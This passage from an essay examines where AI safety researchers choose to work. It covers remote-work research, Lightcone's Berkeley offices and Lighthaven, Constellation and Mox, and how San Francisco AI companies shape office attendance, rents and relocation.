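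The feedback seems to have improved the engineers' work. After the retailer required three days a week in the office, engineers on teams based in one city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on distributed teams. About 3.5% of all programs had such bugs. Junior engineers gained roughly twice as much as the average. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teams, because helping others took time, so looking only at their output might make remote work seem better for everyone.

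Of the large studies, this one examines work most like the engineering at a safety organisation. Much safety research also involves writing and checking code. The engineers were on average 29 years old and had been with the company for 1.4 years, so many were still learning. Theorists working on something like Cartesian frames don't need a colleague to approve every change, as these engineers did, so comments may be a poorer measure of what a junior theorist learns.

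A live-work group could provide more of this contact than an office, but only if someone in it has the knowledge the others need. Three junior researchers sharing a house in the countryside may socialize a lot and still learn less than they would from occasional conversations with an experienced colleague in Berkeley.

### A trial of hybrid work

The best experimental evidence is on hybrid work. For *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) ran a randomised trial with 1,612 graduate employees at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, from August 2021 to January 2022. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came to the office all week.

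Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the office group, a reduction of one third. The reduction was largest among women, from 9.2% to 4.2%. In two years of performance reviews, the two groups' average grades never differed by more than 0.06 on a five-point scale. Bloom and colleagues also found no difference in promotions, in scores for innovation, or in how much code the company's 653 engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce their productivity by 2.6% on average, but by the end they thought it had increased productivity by 1%.

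These results seem to conflict with the retailer's, but Trip.com's staff probably needed less help than the retailer's did, since they were mostly in their mid-thirties and had been there for 6.4 years on average. Even the hybrid group spent three days a week with their colleagues. Reviews and lines of code also might not show whether coworkers were gradually giving each other less advice.

The trial may also have missed harm that affected both groups equally. Employees were assigned to groups by birthday, so one team could include people from both. On Wednesdays and Fridays, an employee in the office group might find half the team's desks empty. If the staff still in the office held more meetings by video and exchanged less advice, as happened at the retailer, their work would have suffered too.

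The fall in resignations is still relevant to safety organisations, which can lose years of experience when one researcher leaves. A small nonprofit could let staff work from home two days a week at little cost. This would have helped a MIRI researcher with a long commute from a quiet suburb, but hybrid staff still have to live within reach of the office, so it would not have let anyone live in Las Vegas for half the rent.

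## The return to shared offices in Berkeley, 2021–2023

From August 2021, people working on AI safety in Berkeley could again see one another every day in shared offices, where several organisations and independent researchers rented or borrowed desks.

A shared office is meant to create chance meetings. The host chooses who may work there and usually serves lunch. If 100 people have access and each comes in three days out of five, 60 of them could be eating lunch in the same room on an average day, whereas drop-in spaces on Gather Town had usually been empty.

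A company office also brings people together, but they all have the same employer, and managers decide who works with whom. A shared office puts people in touch with other organisations, which is the kind of contact that Microsoft's staff lost when they began working from home. Residents of a group house spend more time together, since people in a shared office go home in the evening, but a house has only a few rooms. Its residents also choose one another, while the host of a shared office decides who can work there.

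### How the LessWrong team turned to buildings

The LessWrong team regularly interviewed the site's main contributors about what was holding back their work. By about 2020, the contributors had begun to describe problems that no website feature could fix, Oliver Habryka recalled in *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, a podcast interview. Some wanted to find co-founders, and others a place to discuss ideas in depth. Habryka thought the pandemic had shown how much such places mattered, and had also created an opportunity, because so many people had left the Bay Area that anyone who built there could start afresh.

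In 2021, as soon as it could hold an event, the team invited about 80 people to a retreat called the Sanity and Survival Summit. Anyone who wanted to lead a session had to write a memo of at least two pages instead of giving a talk. Participants read the memo in silence, then questioned the author. The team kept sessions to about ten people so that everyone could speak.

The retreat took place on a ranch with five buildings around a large field. People could talk privately on the porches while staying visible to anyone looking for them. Someone walking towards a group had 10 or 15 metres to judge from people's posture whether they wanted company. This layout later influenced the design of Lighthaven, the team's campus in Berkeley.

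When the retreat ended, the team asked the guests whether it should build a campus. Habryka estimated that 75% to 80% would very seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived, to be part of one. That is about 60 people, whereas mingyuan's household could imagine five people following MIRI to rural New Hampshire. But Habryka expected the answers to be biased, because the team had invited people it already knew and trusted and had asked them just after a successful retreat, following a year and a half mostly at home.

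The team considered San Francisco's Presidio park and Treasure Island, halfway across the bay. It settled on Berkeley because most of the people it wanted to work with were in the East Bay, and their jobs and families made them hard to move. It also renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure, partly because nobody could tell whether "LessWrong" meant the website, the organisation or the team.

### The Lightcone Offices

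In August 2021, Lightcone opened the Lightcone Offices in space rented from WeWork in downtown Berkeley. It had them running within three weeks. The research group FAR AI, the start-up Encultured, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, had their main offices there. Independent researchers and trainees also worked there.

Habryka and Ben Pace, a colleague who helped run the offices, later wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that more than 100 people had roughly permanent access. About 500 to 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and people who came only for parties.

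Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. With around $75,000 a year of Lightcone's own staff time, the total came to $1.4 million a year, or about $14,000 for each of 100 regular members. A room in a Berkeley group house cost $12,000 a year. Lightcone paid about one and a half times as much rent as necessary so that it could leave at short notice.

The full cost was probably higher. Lightcone's income for 2022 included around $3 million to operate the offices. A later budget listed $2.25 million for a year's spending on the offices and the Lighthouses, two other leased properties. These figures cover different periods and items, so the cost can only be estimated as a range.

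According to Pace, Lightcone admitted people whose work on reducing threats to humanity's survival it respected, as well as people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists, for example because they had a major funder or many readers. It turned away people who had broken important norms or whom many others would find off-putting. In the last year, good standing had come to dominate Pace's choices, although he increasingly doubted that it showed good work or good motives. Habryka regretted giving in to social pressure to exclude some interesting but slightly awkward people.

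On January 26, 2023, Pace told members that the offices' last day would be March 24. Lightcone had planned to move the offices to a hotel it was renovating nearby, but decided to close them outright instead.

Some of Pace's reasons were practical. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in the offices to understand what was going wrong there, which took him away from the rest of his team. It was also hard to experiment with an office once people relied on it. Some trainees came for two and a half months, and he would rather have met a larger group at a four-day workshop and then supported the most promising.

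His most important observation was that few new projects had come from collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. If he was right, the chance meetings had largely failed to serve their purpose. He suggested that one reason was that an office leaves out other parts of people's lives, such as socialising. Berkeley had provided those too before 2020, and a New Year's house party had contributed to LessWrong 2.0.

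But Pace was explaining a decision to close the offices, and collaborations can take longer than 18 months to appear. When he interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other members, he heard about benefits he had not known of. Useful advice over lunch may also help a researcher without leading to a project that Pace could have counted.

### Whether gathering people did harm

Habryka's own reason was more fundamental. He had believed that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so it was good to help all of them do more. By 2023 he was no longer confident of this. His argument was roughly as follows:

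1. A shared office helps the people in it do more of whatever they are already doing.
2. Much of what this community does may make the world worse.
3. Lightcone was helping its members fairly indiscriminately.
4. So the offices might be doing harm.

Habryka first cited FTX to support the second premise. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and donor. Habryka thought that other effective altruists had helped Bankman-Fried look trustworthy, and that FTX was an extreme case of a wider disregard for honesty.

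He also worried about the community's effect on AI development. He believed that it had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also suspected that safety researchers had sped up AI investment through their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models easier to sell, and he feared it could make unsafe ones look safe. He had written down many of these concerns in October 2022, before the FTX scandal strengthened his doubts.

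Several readers disagreed. One asked what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023. This is a fair challenge, because a community that once did harm may have changed since, and the offices' members were not OpenAI's founders. Habryka would presumably answer that the same habits were still causing new harm.

Another reader suggested that the offices might have done some good, but not enough to justify their cost. People who think humanity's survival is at stake can easily overlook this possibility, because any project that seems to help even slightly looks to them worth almost any amount of money.

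In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, readers argued about why Anthropic builds some of the most capable models. It might need them for safety research, want influence over its competitors, or want to build advanced AI first. Whether it is good to gather more safety-minded people depends partly on the answer. It looks good if they make AI development safer by founding a company, but dangerous if they mostly add another competitor to a race.

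Pace's observation is in tension with the first premise. If members started few projects together that they would not have started anyway, the offices cannot have sped up much work, good or bad, through collaboration. They could still have done harm by drawing newcomers into the field and giving them free desks, meals and status. Habryka thought harm was likely enough that he could no longer justify the money and effort, though he did not claim to know that the offices were harmful. That is a reason to stop hosting people, but only a weak reason for them to leave Berkeley.

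He also described a harm that would arise even if the community's projects were good. Many alignment researchers had told him they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and thought better after leaving or keeping their distance. He did not know whether their work had improved. He felt the new offices had made people more anxious about being left out of an inner circle, and he was anxious about it himself. But he suspected some of his unhappiness came from watching a social scene he had liked become more professional.

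*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, made a similar case from outside. It argued that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas come to dominate the field. It acknowledged that close ties also help people collaborate and share information quickly. However, many of the habits it criticised, such as publishing on LessWrong instead of in academic journals, do not depend on living nearby. Dispersing the researchers would probably weaken the effect of shared friendships and workplaces but leave much of the groupthink.

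### The Rose Garden Inn

Lightcone had been looking for a permanent site before it closed the offices. Habryka searched the East Bay property by property on Google Maps and found eight or nine candidates. The best was the Rose Garden Inn, a neglected Berkeley hotel whose Tripadvisor rating had fallen from 3.8 to 2.3 in four years. Before buying the hotel, Lightcone rented all of it for two months, held events there and began renovating the worst rooms. This gave Lightcone a better idea of what the repairs would cost.

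Habryka signed the final purchase agreement on November 8, 2022, the week FTX collapsed. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn lent about $16.5 million for the purchase, and the mortgage later grew to about $20 million with the renovations. In *The deep lore of Lighthaven*, Habryka wrote that he went ahead partly because the hotel depended less on other people's generosity than LessWrong did. Lightcone could charge people to use a building, but could find no good way to charge them to read a website. Still, he did not expect at the time that the campus would ever break even.

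The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet. It mostly hosts conferences and residential programmes. In one recent year, it was booked for 41 of 52 weekends.

When readers asked why Lightcone had closed one space for fear of doing harm and then opened a grander one, Habryka listed several differences. Lighthaven charged for most things, which he thought made people less inclined to flatter their hosts. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, worked there permanently, and he wanted that number to grow very slowly. Its events also drew people from outside the community.

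These changes give Lightcone more control over whom it helps for free, which addresses the third premise. They do less to address the second, because a paying customer can also do harm. In the 2025 post *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Habryka replied that many of the post's claims about him and Lightcone were false.

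Lighthaven has come close to paying for itself. In late 2024, Habryka expected it to bring in $2.7 million to $2.8 million in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in its next annual appeal that the campus had earned about $3.2 million that year and cost $3.6 million. The cost included $1 million in interest, so Lighthaven would have made about $600,000 if the property had been free of debt. Donors covered the $400,000 shortfall and another $1 million interest payment, which Lightcone had postponed from 2024, when it nearly ran out of money. In 2024, FTX also sued to recover its donations, and staff cut their own pay.

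Lightcone said it needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, and with less than $1.4 million it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven. By June 2026, the donation page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155.

### Constellation, FAR Labs and MATS

Other groups opened shared offices in Berkeley. FAR AI, one of the three main tenants of the Lightcone Offices, started its own in March 2023, the month those offices closed. In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR AI reported that its downtown office had grown to about 30 members, mostly from four organisations. By October 2025 it had more than 40, according to a job advertisement titled *Co-working Space Manager*.

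Constellation was running by October 2022 and is now much larger. It is probably the co-working space that MIRI recalled helping to set up. According to Redwood Research's staff profile *Nate Thomas*, one of Redwood's founders went on to run Constellation. In mid-2025, Constellation's job advertisement *Head of Communications* put attendance at over 100 people a week and the core staff at 17. In May 2026, The Impact Job's employer profile *Constellation Institute* put attendance at over 200 people a week. Constellation's website lists 33 staff, including an executive chef.

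Meals are part of how Constellation works. Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, told Constellation that every lunch led to rich discussions about the future of AI. Constellation chose this remark for its website, so it is weak evidence of how often such discussions change anyone's research, but it does show that at least one head of an organisation valued the contact that shared offices are meant to provide.

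Constellation also trains newcomers. Its *Astra Fellowship* brings people to Berkeley for five months and pays them $8,400 a month, plus a budget for computing and other research costs. Participants have to attend in person, so the programme brings in people who might otherwise have stayed at home and taken an online course.

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, has a similar effect. Its participants used the Lightcone Offices, and by late 2024 it was running twice a year at Lighthaven. Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Habryka hoped that a few participants in such programmes would stay and join the small permanent group.

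### Why people came back

Vaccines became available to all American adults in the spring of 2021, a few months before the Lightcone Offices opened. They made indoor work safe enough for most people, which helps explain the timing. They do not explain why people gathered in Berkeley, since people could also meet again in Boston or Oxford.

Funding explains the scale of the return better than it explains the choice of Berkeley. Large grants let Lightcone offer free desks and meals. It had usually relied on Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its FTX money came in 2022, after the offices had opened. Habryka said FTX paid for almost none of Lighthaven, although Lightcone later judged that nobody would have risked funding it without the optimism FTX had created. FTX money cannot have been essential to the return as a whole, since FAR Labs opened four months after FTX collapsed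 and Constellation kept growing.

A new organisation of five people would have struggled to provide a good office with lunch on its own, but could easily join a shared one. Because many technology companies had stayed remote, some landlords also accepted monthly leases where they would once have insisted on a year or two. These conditions existed in other cities too, but organisations that wanted to hire or work with people already in Berkeley had a particular reason to choose it.

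After a year and a half with little company, the summit guests said they wanted more of it. Habryka thought he had got through the pandemic only because he shared a group house with his colleagues. Enough of the guests' friends were still in or near Berkeley to draw them there rather than to another city. The members who had stayed through lockdown therefore mattered out of proportion to their numbers. Even 100 people, roughly the number that mingyuan's recollection implies, were enough to give others a reason to return, and far more than any rival location could offer.

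### Returnees and newcomers

Nobody seems to have recorded how many people in the new offices had lived in Berkeley before the pandemic. The community had about 400 members in 2019, and 500 to 600 people used the Lightcone Offices, so even if every 2019 member had visited, roughly 100 to 200 users would have been new. The true number was probably much higher, because many of the 2019 members did not work in the fields that the offices served. But some of the new users were only passing through, so this is weak evidence of how many people moved to Berkeley.

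Habryka and Pace both noticed a change in who was around. Pace saw many more effective altruists who seemed to be looking for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. Habryka thought vigorous recruitment by effective altruists had displaced much of the local rationalist community, and that several researchers he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away. Both men were unhappy with the change and may have exaggerated it, but their account agrees with that of mingyuan, who had a different role and was describing the community as a whole.

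The old community influenced the new one more than these numbers suggest. Habryka had been in the Bay Area for years, and he already knew the summit guests whose answers encouraged him to build. But MATS and Astra were bringing in people who had never lived in Berkeley, so busy offices do not confirm Vaniver's forecast that most members would stay or come back.

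## The pull of the San Francisco AI companies since 2023

The shared offices in Berkeley served a few hundred people, while the AI companies across the bay in San Francisco were hiring thousands. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and about 5,300 by the time it filed for a stock market listing in 2026, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The News International's *From AI layoffs to hiring frenzy*.

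Most of these people do not work on safety, and neither company seems to publish the number who do. If only 5% of those at Anthropic worked on safety, that would be about 265 people, two thirds the size of the whole Bay Area community in 2019.

### Two kinds of pull

Some people come to or stay in the Bay Area to live near members of the community, whoever employs them, and others do so for a job they want that has to be done in an office there. Both reasons can apply to the same person, as they did to Vaniver, who stayed in the Bay Area after leaving MIRI.

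If people have come since 2023 mainly for the community, they should have gone to Berkeley, where the community had its houses and shared offices, and businesses with no connection to it should have had no reason to follow. If they have come mainly for the employers, activity should have shifted towards San Francisco, and unconnected businesses should have moved there too.

Lightspeed Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic, took a 12-year lease on a new headquarters in San Francisco, according to The Real Deal's *AI-focused firm ditches Menlo Park for San Francisco* (2026). It is keeping an office in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley. Lightspeed has good reason to be near the companies it funds but no obvious interest in being near rationalists.

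### Offices and rents in San Francisco

OpenAI's offices in San Francisco passed a million square feet in 2025, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces HumanX AI Conference Coming to San Francisco*. In January 2026, Anthropic leased an entire 27-storey, 420,000-square-foot tower for 13 years, according to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026). Lightcone, by contrast, had paid extra rent in Berkeley to be able to leave at short notice. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Office Leasing Surges* put the AI sector's share of the city's occupied office space at 13.4%.

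The AI boom had already begun when San Francisco rents started to climb. The rental site Zumper put the city's median rent for a one-bedroom flat at $2,790 a month in June 2021, according to KTVU's *San Francisco rent prices hit new records* (2026). The median changed little over the next three years, then rose by 12.5% in the year to June 2025 and about 22% in the year after that. In September 2026, the mayor declared a "rent emergency" and called for a 10% cap on increases, according to CBS News' *San Francisco one-bedroom rents at record high, up 25% year-over-year, report finds*.

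By November 2026, the gap with the East Bay was large. CBS News' *San Francisco one-bedroom rents up 26% in a year* gives these figures, again from Zumper:

| Median one-bedroom rent, November 2026 | Per month | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,410 | +26% |
| Oakland, next to Berkeley | $2,120 | +8.7% |

Zumper attributed the rise in San Francisco partly to hiring by AI companies and to office attendance rules, but stressed that the biggest problem was a housing shortage. Oakland had recently gained many new flats, so demand explains only part of the gap between the two cities. There are also far too few safety researchers to move a city's rents by themselves. The figures are therefore only a rough sign of where AI industry employees want to live, though safety researchers at the same companies probably face similar choices.

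The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021, when San Francisco rents were low and Anthropic was less than a year old. The AI companies' hiring therefore cannot explain much of the first return to Berkeley. It explains the growth in San Francisco from about 2024 much better.

### What the companies require

Many technology companies let their staff work from home in 2020 and later called them back for part of the week. By late 2026, the main AI companies all expected staff to spend some time in the office, but the amount varied widely.

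OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, who would work on making AI agents safer, places the job in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation. In another safety listing, OpenAI lets staff work from home on Thursdays and Fridays. If most people follow that pattern, the whole team is in from Monday to Wednesday, which avoids the half-empty office that some Trip.com employees may have found on Wednesdays and Fridays. In the same listing, OpenAI encourages people who would prefer another location to apply anyway, because the arrangements may change.

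Anthropic requires much less, expecting staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices, though some jobs require more. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, the rule was still in force in August 2026, when the company sent its San Francisco employees home for two days because it feared a strike by security guards.

The figure seems to have changed little since Anthropic was new. At the time, an employee answering questions from prospective engineers also gave it as 25%, although the time had to be spent in San Francisco. The employee said the rule certainly lost the company some talent, but so far thought the benefits to its culture were worth it. Most of the friction with remote colleagues came from time zone differences, so Anthropic could one day specify a time zone instead of a place.

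Google DeepMind is part of Google, which already required at least three days a week in the office in 2023. That June, Google said it would enforce the rule more strictly by tracking entry badges, and might consider attendance in performance reviews, according to CNN's *Silicon Valley escalates the battle over returning to the office*. Because the policy was company-wide, it is only a rough guide to what DeepMind's safety researchers were doing three years later.

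METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests whether advanced AI models could pose a catastrophic threat. Its technical staff are in the office three to five days a week, according to its advertisement for a *Chief Information Security Officer*, which was still online in September 2026.

| Employer | Time in the office | Days in a month with 21 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 25% | About 5 |
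| OpenAI (safety roles) | Three days a week | About 13 |
| Google | At least three days a week | About 13 |
| METR (technical staff) | Three to five days a week | 13 to 21 |

These attendance rules cannot explain why people have moved towards San Francisco, because Anthropic, which is based there, has the loosest rule, and METR, in Berkeley, describes the fullest attendance. Under Anthropic's rule, the researcher who moved to Las Vegas in 2020 could have kept his cheaper flat and spent one week a month in the office. Some employees do live like this, but most are in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, according to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

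Many of them therefore live closer than the rule requires. Some may have jobs with stricter requirements, worry that colleagues will overlook them if they are rarely in the office, have partners with jobs nearby, or like living near their friends. SFist put Anthropic's local staff at 1,300 of 2,500 worldwide in January 2026, so almost half worked elsewhere. Neither figure covers safety staff separately.

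### Mox opens in San Francisco

By early 2025, the AI companies were in San Francisco and the main shared offices for AI safety were in Berkeley. Austin, who had started the prediction market Manifold and worked at the charitable funding platform Manifund, often wondered about this separation while stuck in traffic on the Bay Bridge. He recalled in *Fundraising for Mox* that he asked the leaders of Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy why San Francisco had no hub. They thought one made sense and hoped somebody else would build it.

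Lightcone chose Berkeley in 2021 because the people it wanted were already in the East Bay. That reason became weaker as the AI companies hired more people in San Francisco. One reader of Austin's appeal observed that people travel between Berkeley and San Francisco less than an outsider might expect.

Mox opened on February 15, 2025, with $300,000 from Manifund, according to its *An incubator & community space in SF*. Within six weeks it had more than 40 members and had held 20 events. Austin gave several reasons it might fail. Shared offices make little money, and several similar places had closed, including the Lightcone Offices. Working side by side might distract people or encourage groupthink. He also wondered whether most of the interesting work in San Francisco happened inside the AI companies, in which case fewer people would need a place like Mox.

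A year later, Mox had grown to four floors and 40,000 square feet. Shu (2026), in *Mox is the largest AI safety community space in San Francisco*, counted 183 active members, 15 private offices and 377 events in the first year. On a typical day, 50 to 80 people worked there. Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000, and relied on donations for the rest.

Mox's guest scheme was meant for people who worked elsewhere. *Introducing the Mox Guest Program* (Austin and Shu, 2025) offered staff of partner organisations two free visits a month. The first partners included MIRI, Redwood Research, FAR AI and Lightcone, all with strong ties to Berkeley. Guests could use the desks, meeting rooms and gym, and attend members' events. By early 2026, the scheme had 19 partner organisations and 144 participants. The head of the forecasting site Metaculus told Mox that his colleagues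 visited San Francisco a couple of times a month and reliably ran into people they knew there.

Two visits a month help someone with meetings in the city, but they would not replace a Berkeley office. The scheme is stronger evidence that the Berkeley organisations wanted contact with San Francisco than that they were moving there.

Mox had more trouble attracting the companies' own employees. In a planning note for 2026, it said that one of its original hopes had been to give them somewhere to go on evenings and weekends, and that it was not doing a great job of this. Its building on Mission Street was cheap and easy to reach, but it was in a run-down area and too far to walk to from many of the companies. Mox also said in the note that it had far fewer safety organisations in its offices than Constellation, partly because they were still in Berkeley.

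A simpler reason may be that the companies already provide much of what a shared office offers. Anthropic's employees get free meals at work and have colleagues with similar interests, while an independent researcher has to find both somewhere else.

### Whether METR moved

According to the planning note, METR was then thinking about moving to San Francisco's Financial District to be very close to the major AI companies, and Mox considered sharing the space or opening an events venue nearby.

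METR does not appear to have announced such a move, though it may have kept discussing the idea, and it was still hiring for Berkeley through September. An engineering role that METR (2026) posted in March was on-site there. Its August listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* and its September advertisement for a security chief both described technical staff as working in the Berkeley office.

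METR then placed some of its employees inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organisations beginning similar work at OpenAI. The rules for that work provided for a secure on-site environment.

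Six METR staff could work at Anthropic while their colleagues stayed in Berkeley. This gave METR much of the benefit of a nearby office without requiring everyone to change their commute. It also left the team more spread out, so METR may have to work harder to keep those six in touch with everyone else.

### People who fit neither explanation

Some people return to the Bay Area for reasons largely unrelated to AI companies or rationalists. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced a move back to the Bay for family reasons. The researcher was sorry to leave and planned to start an alignment research nonprofit rather than join a company.

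Family explains the timing and destination of this researcher's move better than the Bay Area's AI industry does, though anyone counting arrivals would probably attribute the move to the industry. The region's funders and potential staff may still have made it an easier place to start a nonprofit, but the researcher did not give that as a reason for moving. Other arrivals may also have had reasons they never made public.

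Remote workers are also hard to classify. In spring 2025, METR advertised a research job that was preferably in Berkeley but open to hybrid or remote staff. The 2026 cyberforensics listing was also flexible, but in-person work was strongly preferred for the security chief job. A shortage of candidates may explain some of this flexibility. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

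A researcher can work for a Berkeley organisation without ever moving there. An employer may therefore bring someone into the field without affecting rents or the number of people at Constellation.

The best evidence that large employers can draw safety researchers to a city comes from London. Google DeepMind has most of its staff in London and at other sites outside the United States, and the AI Security Institute is also in London. Researchers have gathered around these employers even though Berkeley's group houses and shared offices are 5,000 miles away.

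But San Francisco has also attracted London's employers. In May 2024, when the UK AI Safety Institute had just over 30 staff in London, it announced plans for a San Francisco office. It wanted to be closer to OpenAI and Anthropic and to recruit from the Bay Area, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A British government body had no need to join the Berkeley community, so this looks like a response to the companies and the local supply of engineers. The institute kept its main office in London.

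### Rules, pay and company

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of safety researchers about why they moved to San Francisco, so the motives can't be given percentages. But the available evidence suggests which ones matter more.

Pay must be part of the pull. OpenAI's employees received stock worth about $1.5 million each on average, according to Antena 3's *Ce salarii au angajații OpenAI*, a Romanian report that drew on the Wall Street Journal. In visa applications for foreign workers, OpenAI listed base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for AI researchers. The stock figure covers the whole company and the salaries cover particular jobs, so they may not be typical of safety staff.

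Nonprofits can compete on salary but have no stock to offer. METR advertised its engineering job at $285,548 to $428,581 a year, well within the range for OpenAI's research engineers. Someone who chooses METR over OpenAI may therefore give up little salary but a great deal of stock.

High pay also makes the city's rents affordable. A one-bedroom flat costs about $27,500 a year more to rent in San Francisco than in Oakland, which is about 11% of the lowest of those researcher salaries before tax. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month. The median flat would take more than half of that in San Francisco and a quarter in Oakland. The companies' success may therefore help keep trainees and independent researchers on the Berkeley side of the bay, while drawing better-paid people to San Francisco.

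Pay explains why someone joins OpenAI more directly than why they live in San Francisco. The same stock would be attractive in Phoenix, and would probably go further there because rent is lower. OpenAI's three-day office rule ties the job to the city. Anthropic's jobs are less closely tied to it, so wanting to be near colleagues, friends or a partner's job probably explains more of people's choices. Access to unreleased models gives some researchers another reason to be there.

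Colleagues can also draw people to a company, as they do to a community. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, Sukheja reported. Amodei has an interest in saying so, and the safety campaigner Nathan Calvin listed nine of the company's actions that he thought undermined its commitments. Still, someone who moves to work with people who share their worries about AI is drawn by both an employer and a community. If many of Anthropic's safety staff chose it partly for this reason, some of what drew people to the Berkeley community now draws them to the company.

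Employers explain the shift towards San Francisco since 2023 better than the community does, because they account for its location, its timing and the arrival of firms like Lightspeed. The community better explains why METR, Constellation and Lighthaven stayed in Berkeley while much of the industry grew across the bay. A large AI company leaving the region would test the two explanations more clearly, because its safety staff would have to choose between their jobs and their friends.

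### The argument over the Bay as the default

Many effective altruists and rationalists have treated the Bay Area as the natural place to move, but others have objected. Around 2022, before the companies' fastest growth, one effective altruist argued that the American movement should be centred on the East Coast, between Boston and Washington. The region has more leading universities to recruit from, and people working on pandemics and government policy were already there. Its cities are closer to one another and to Europe. The writer also thought that leaving the Bay Area would save money and reduce the movement's association with Silicon Valley.

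The proposal made an exception for people working on AI safety, who the writer accepted might be best placed in the Bay. The writer mainly wanted founders of new organisations, programmes and events to consider the East. One reader replied that anyone who considers AI the most pressing risk has an "ironclad" case for keeping the main hub near the leading companies. Another objected that DeepMind was mostly in London and that, in one ranking of the top 20 universities for AI, only Stanford was in the Bay Area, while five were on the East Coast.

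The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 has given people who want to work at or with those companies more reason to live in the Bay Area. It gives little extra reason to someone studying pandemics or to an academic computer scientist. Even with that growth, New York is not always cheaper than San Francisco. In November 2026, a one-bedroom flat in New York cost $200 a month more than in San Francisco, CBS News reported, although two people sharing a two-bedroom flat would each have saved about $395 a month by choosing New York.

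Some of the objections resembled those of 2020. Persuading several organisations to relocate could take each of them weeks or months of work. One reader thought it unfair to count Boston, New York and Washington as a single hub, because people in different cities could not easily meet every week. Another had lived in Utah, the centre of the Mormon church, and had seen members elsewhere feel isolated and drift away. This reader feared a single centre would have the same effect on effective altruists elsewhere.

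A later essay urged rationalists to think carefully before moving to the Bay. A writer who had been heavily involved in the New York community before moving to Berkeley welcomed the advice but was very glad to have moved, calling it "an incredibly good decision" for their social life. Berkeley offered much more of what had attracted them to rationalist gatherings, and they could spend nearly every free hour with friends from the community, as they wanted to.

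This is one happy person's account, but it shows that people were still moving for the community after the AI companies had become the larger draw. The writer admitted to having been lucky. Some people who arrived without a job in the field had reportedly taken years to find good company, like the newcomers who complained in the late 2010s. The writer thought plenty of other cities would do for anyone satisfied with a weekly meetup and a couple of festivals a year at Lighthaven. An organiser trying to schedule a board game night in Boston had just found only one evening that week without a competing event.

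## Which AI safety work needs people in the same place

An employer's attendance rule may require more or less time in the office than the work needs. OpenAI asks some of its safety researchers to be in the office more than twice as many days as Anthropic's minimum, although both want people to make AI models safer.

When someone says that a job needs co-location, they may be making any of three claims:

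- The work is impossible apart. If a company lets people run an unreleased model only on computers in its own building, nobody can run it from Reno.
- The work is worse apart. Two researchers can settle a question over video, but it takes them three days instead of one.
- The work is worse apart by more than being together costs. The two days they would save are worth more than the extra rent, the office and the candidates who turn the job down because they don't want to move.

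Most arguments for offices show only that work is worse apart. That is a weak reason to require attendance, because many kinds of work go a little worse over video and it is expensive to gather people in Berkeley or San Francisco. A full argument for requiring it would run like this:

1. The work depends on secured access, tacit knowledge, fast joint decisions or trust.
2. People who work apart have trouble getting what the work depends on.
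3. The resulting loss is greater than the cost of gathering.
4. So the people who do this work should be in the same place.

The second premise is much stronger for some of these things than for others. Secured access works well over a network if the owner allows it. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on remotely, and the online retailer's engineers gave one another less feedback when they stopped sitting together. Fast joint decisions matter a lot to a team that often changes its plans but very little to one that plans once a quarter. Trust probably takes longest to build at a distance, but people who already trust one another can keep working together after one of them moves away.

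### The LessWrong team's estimate

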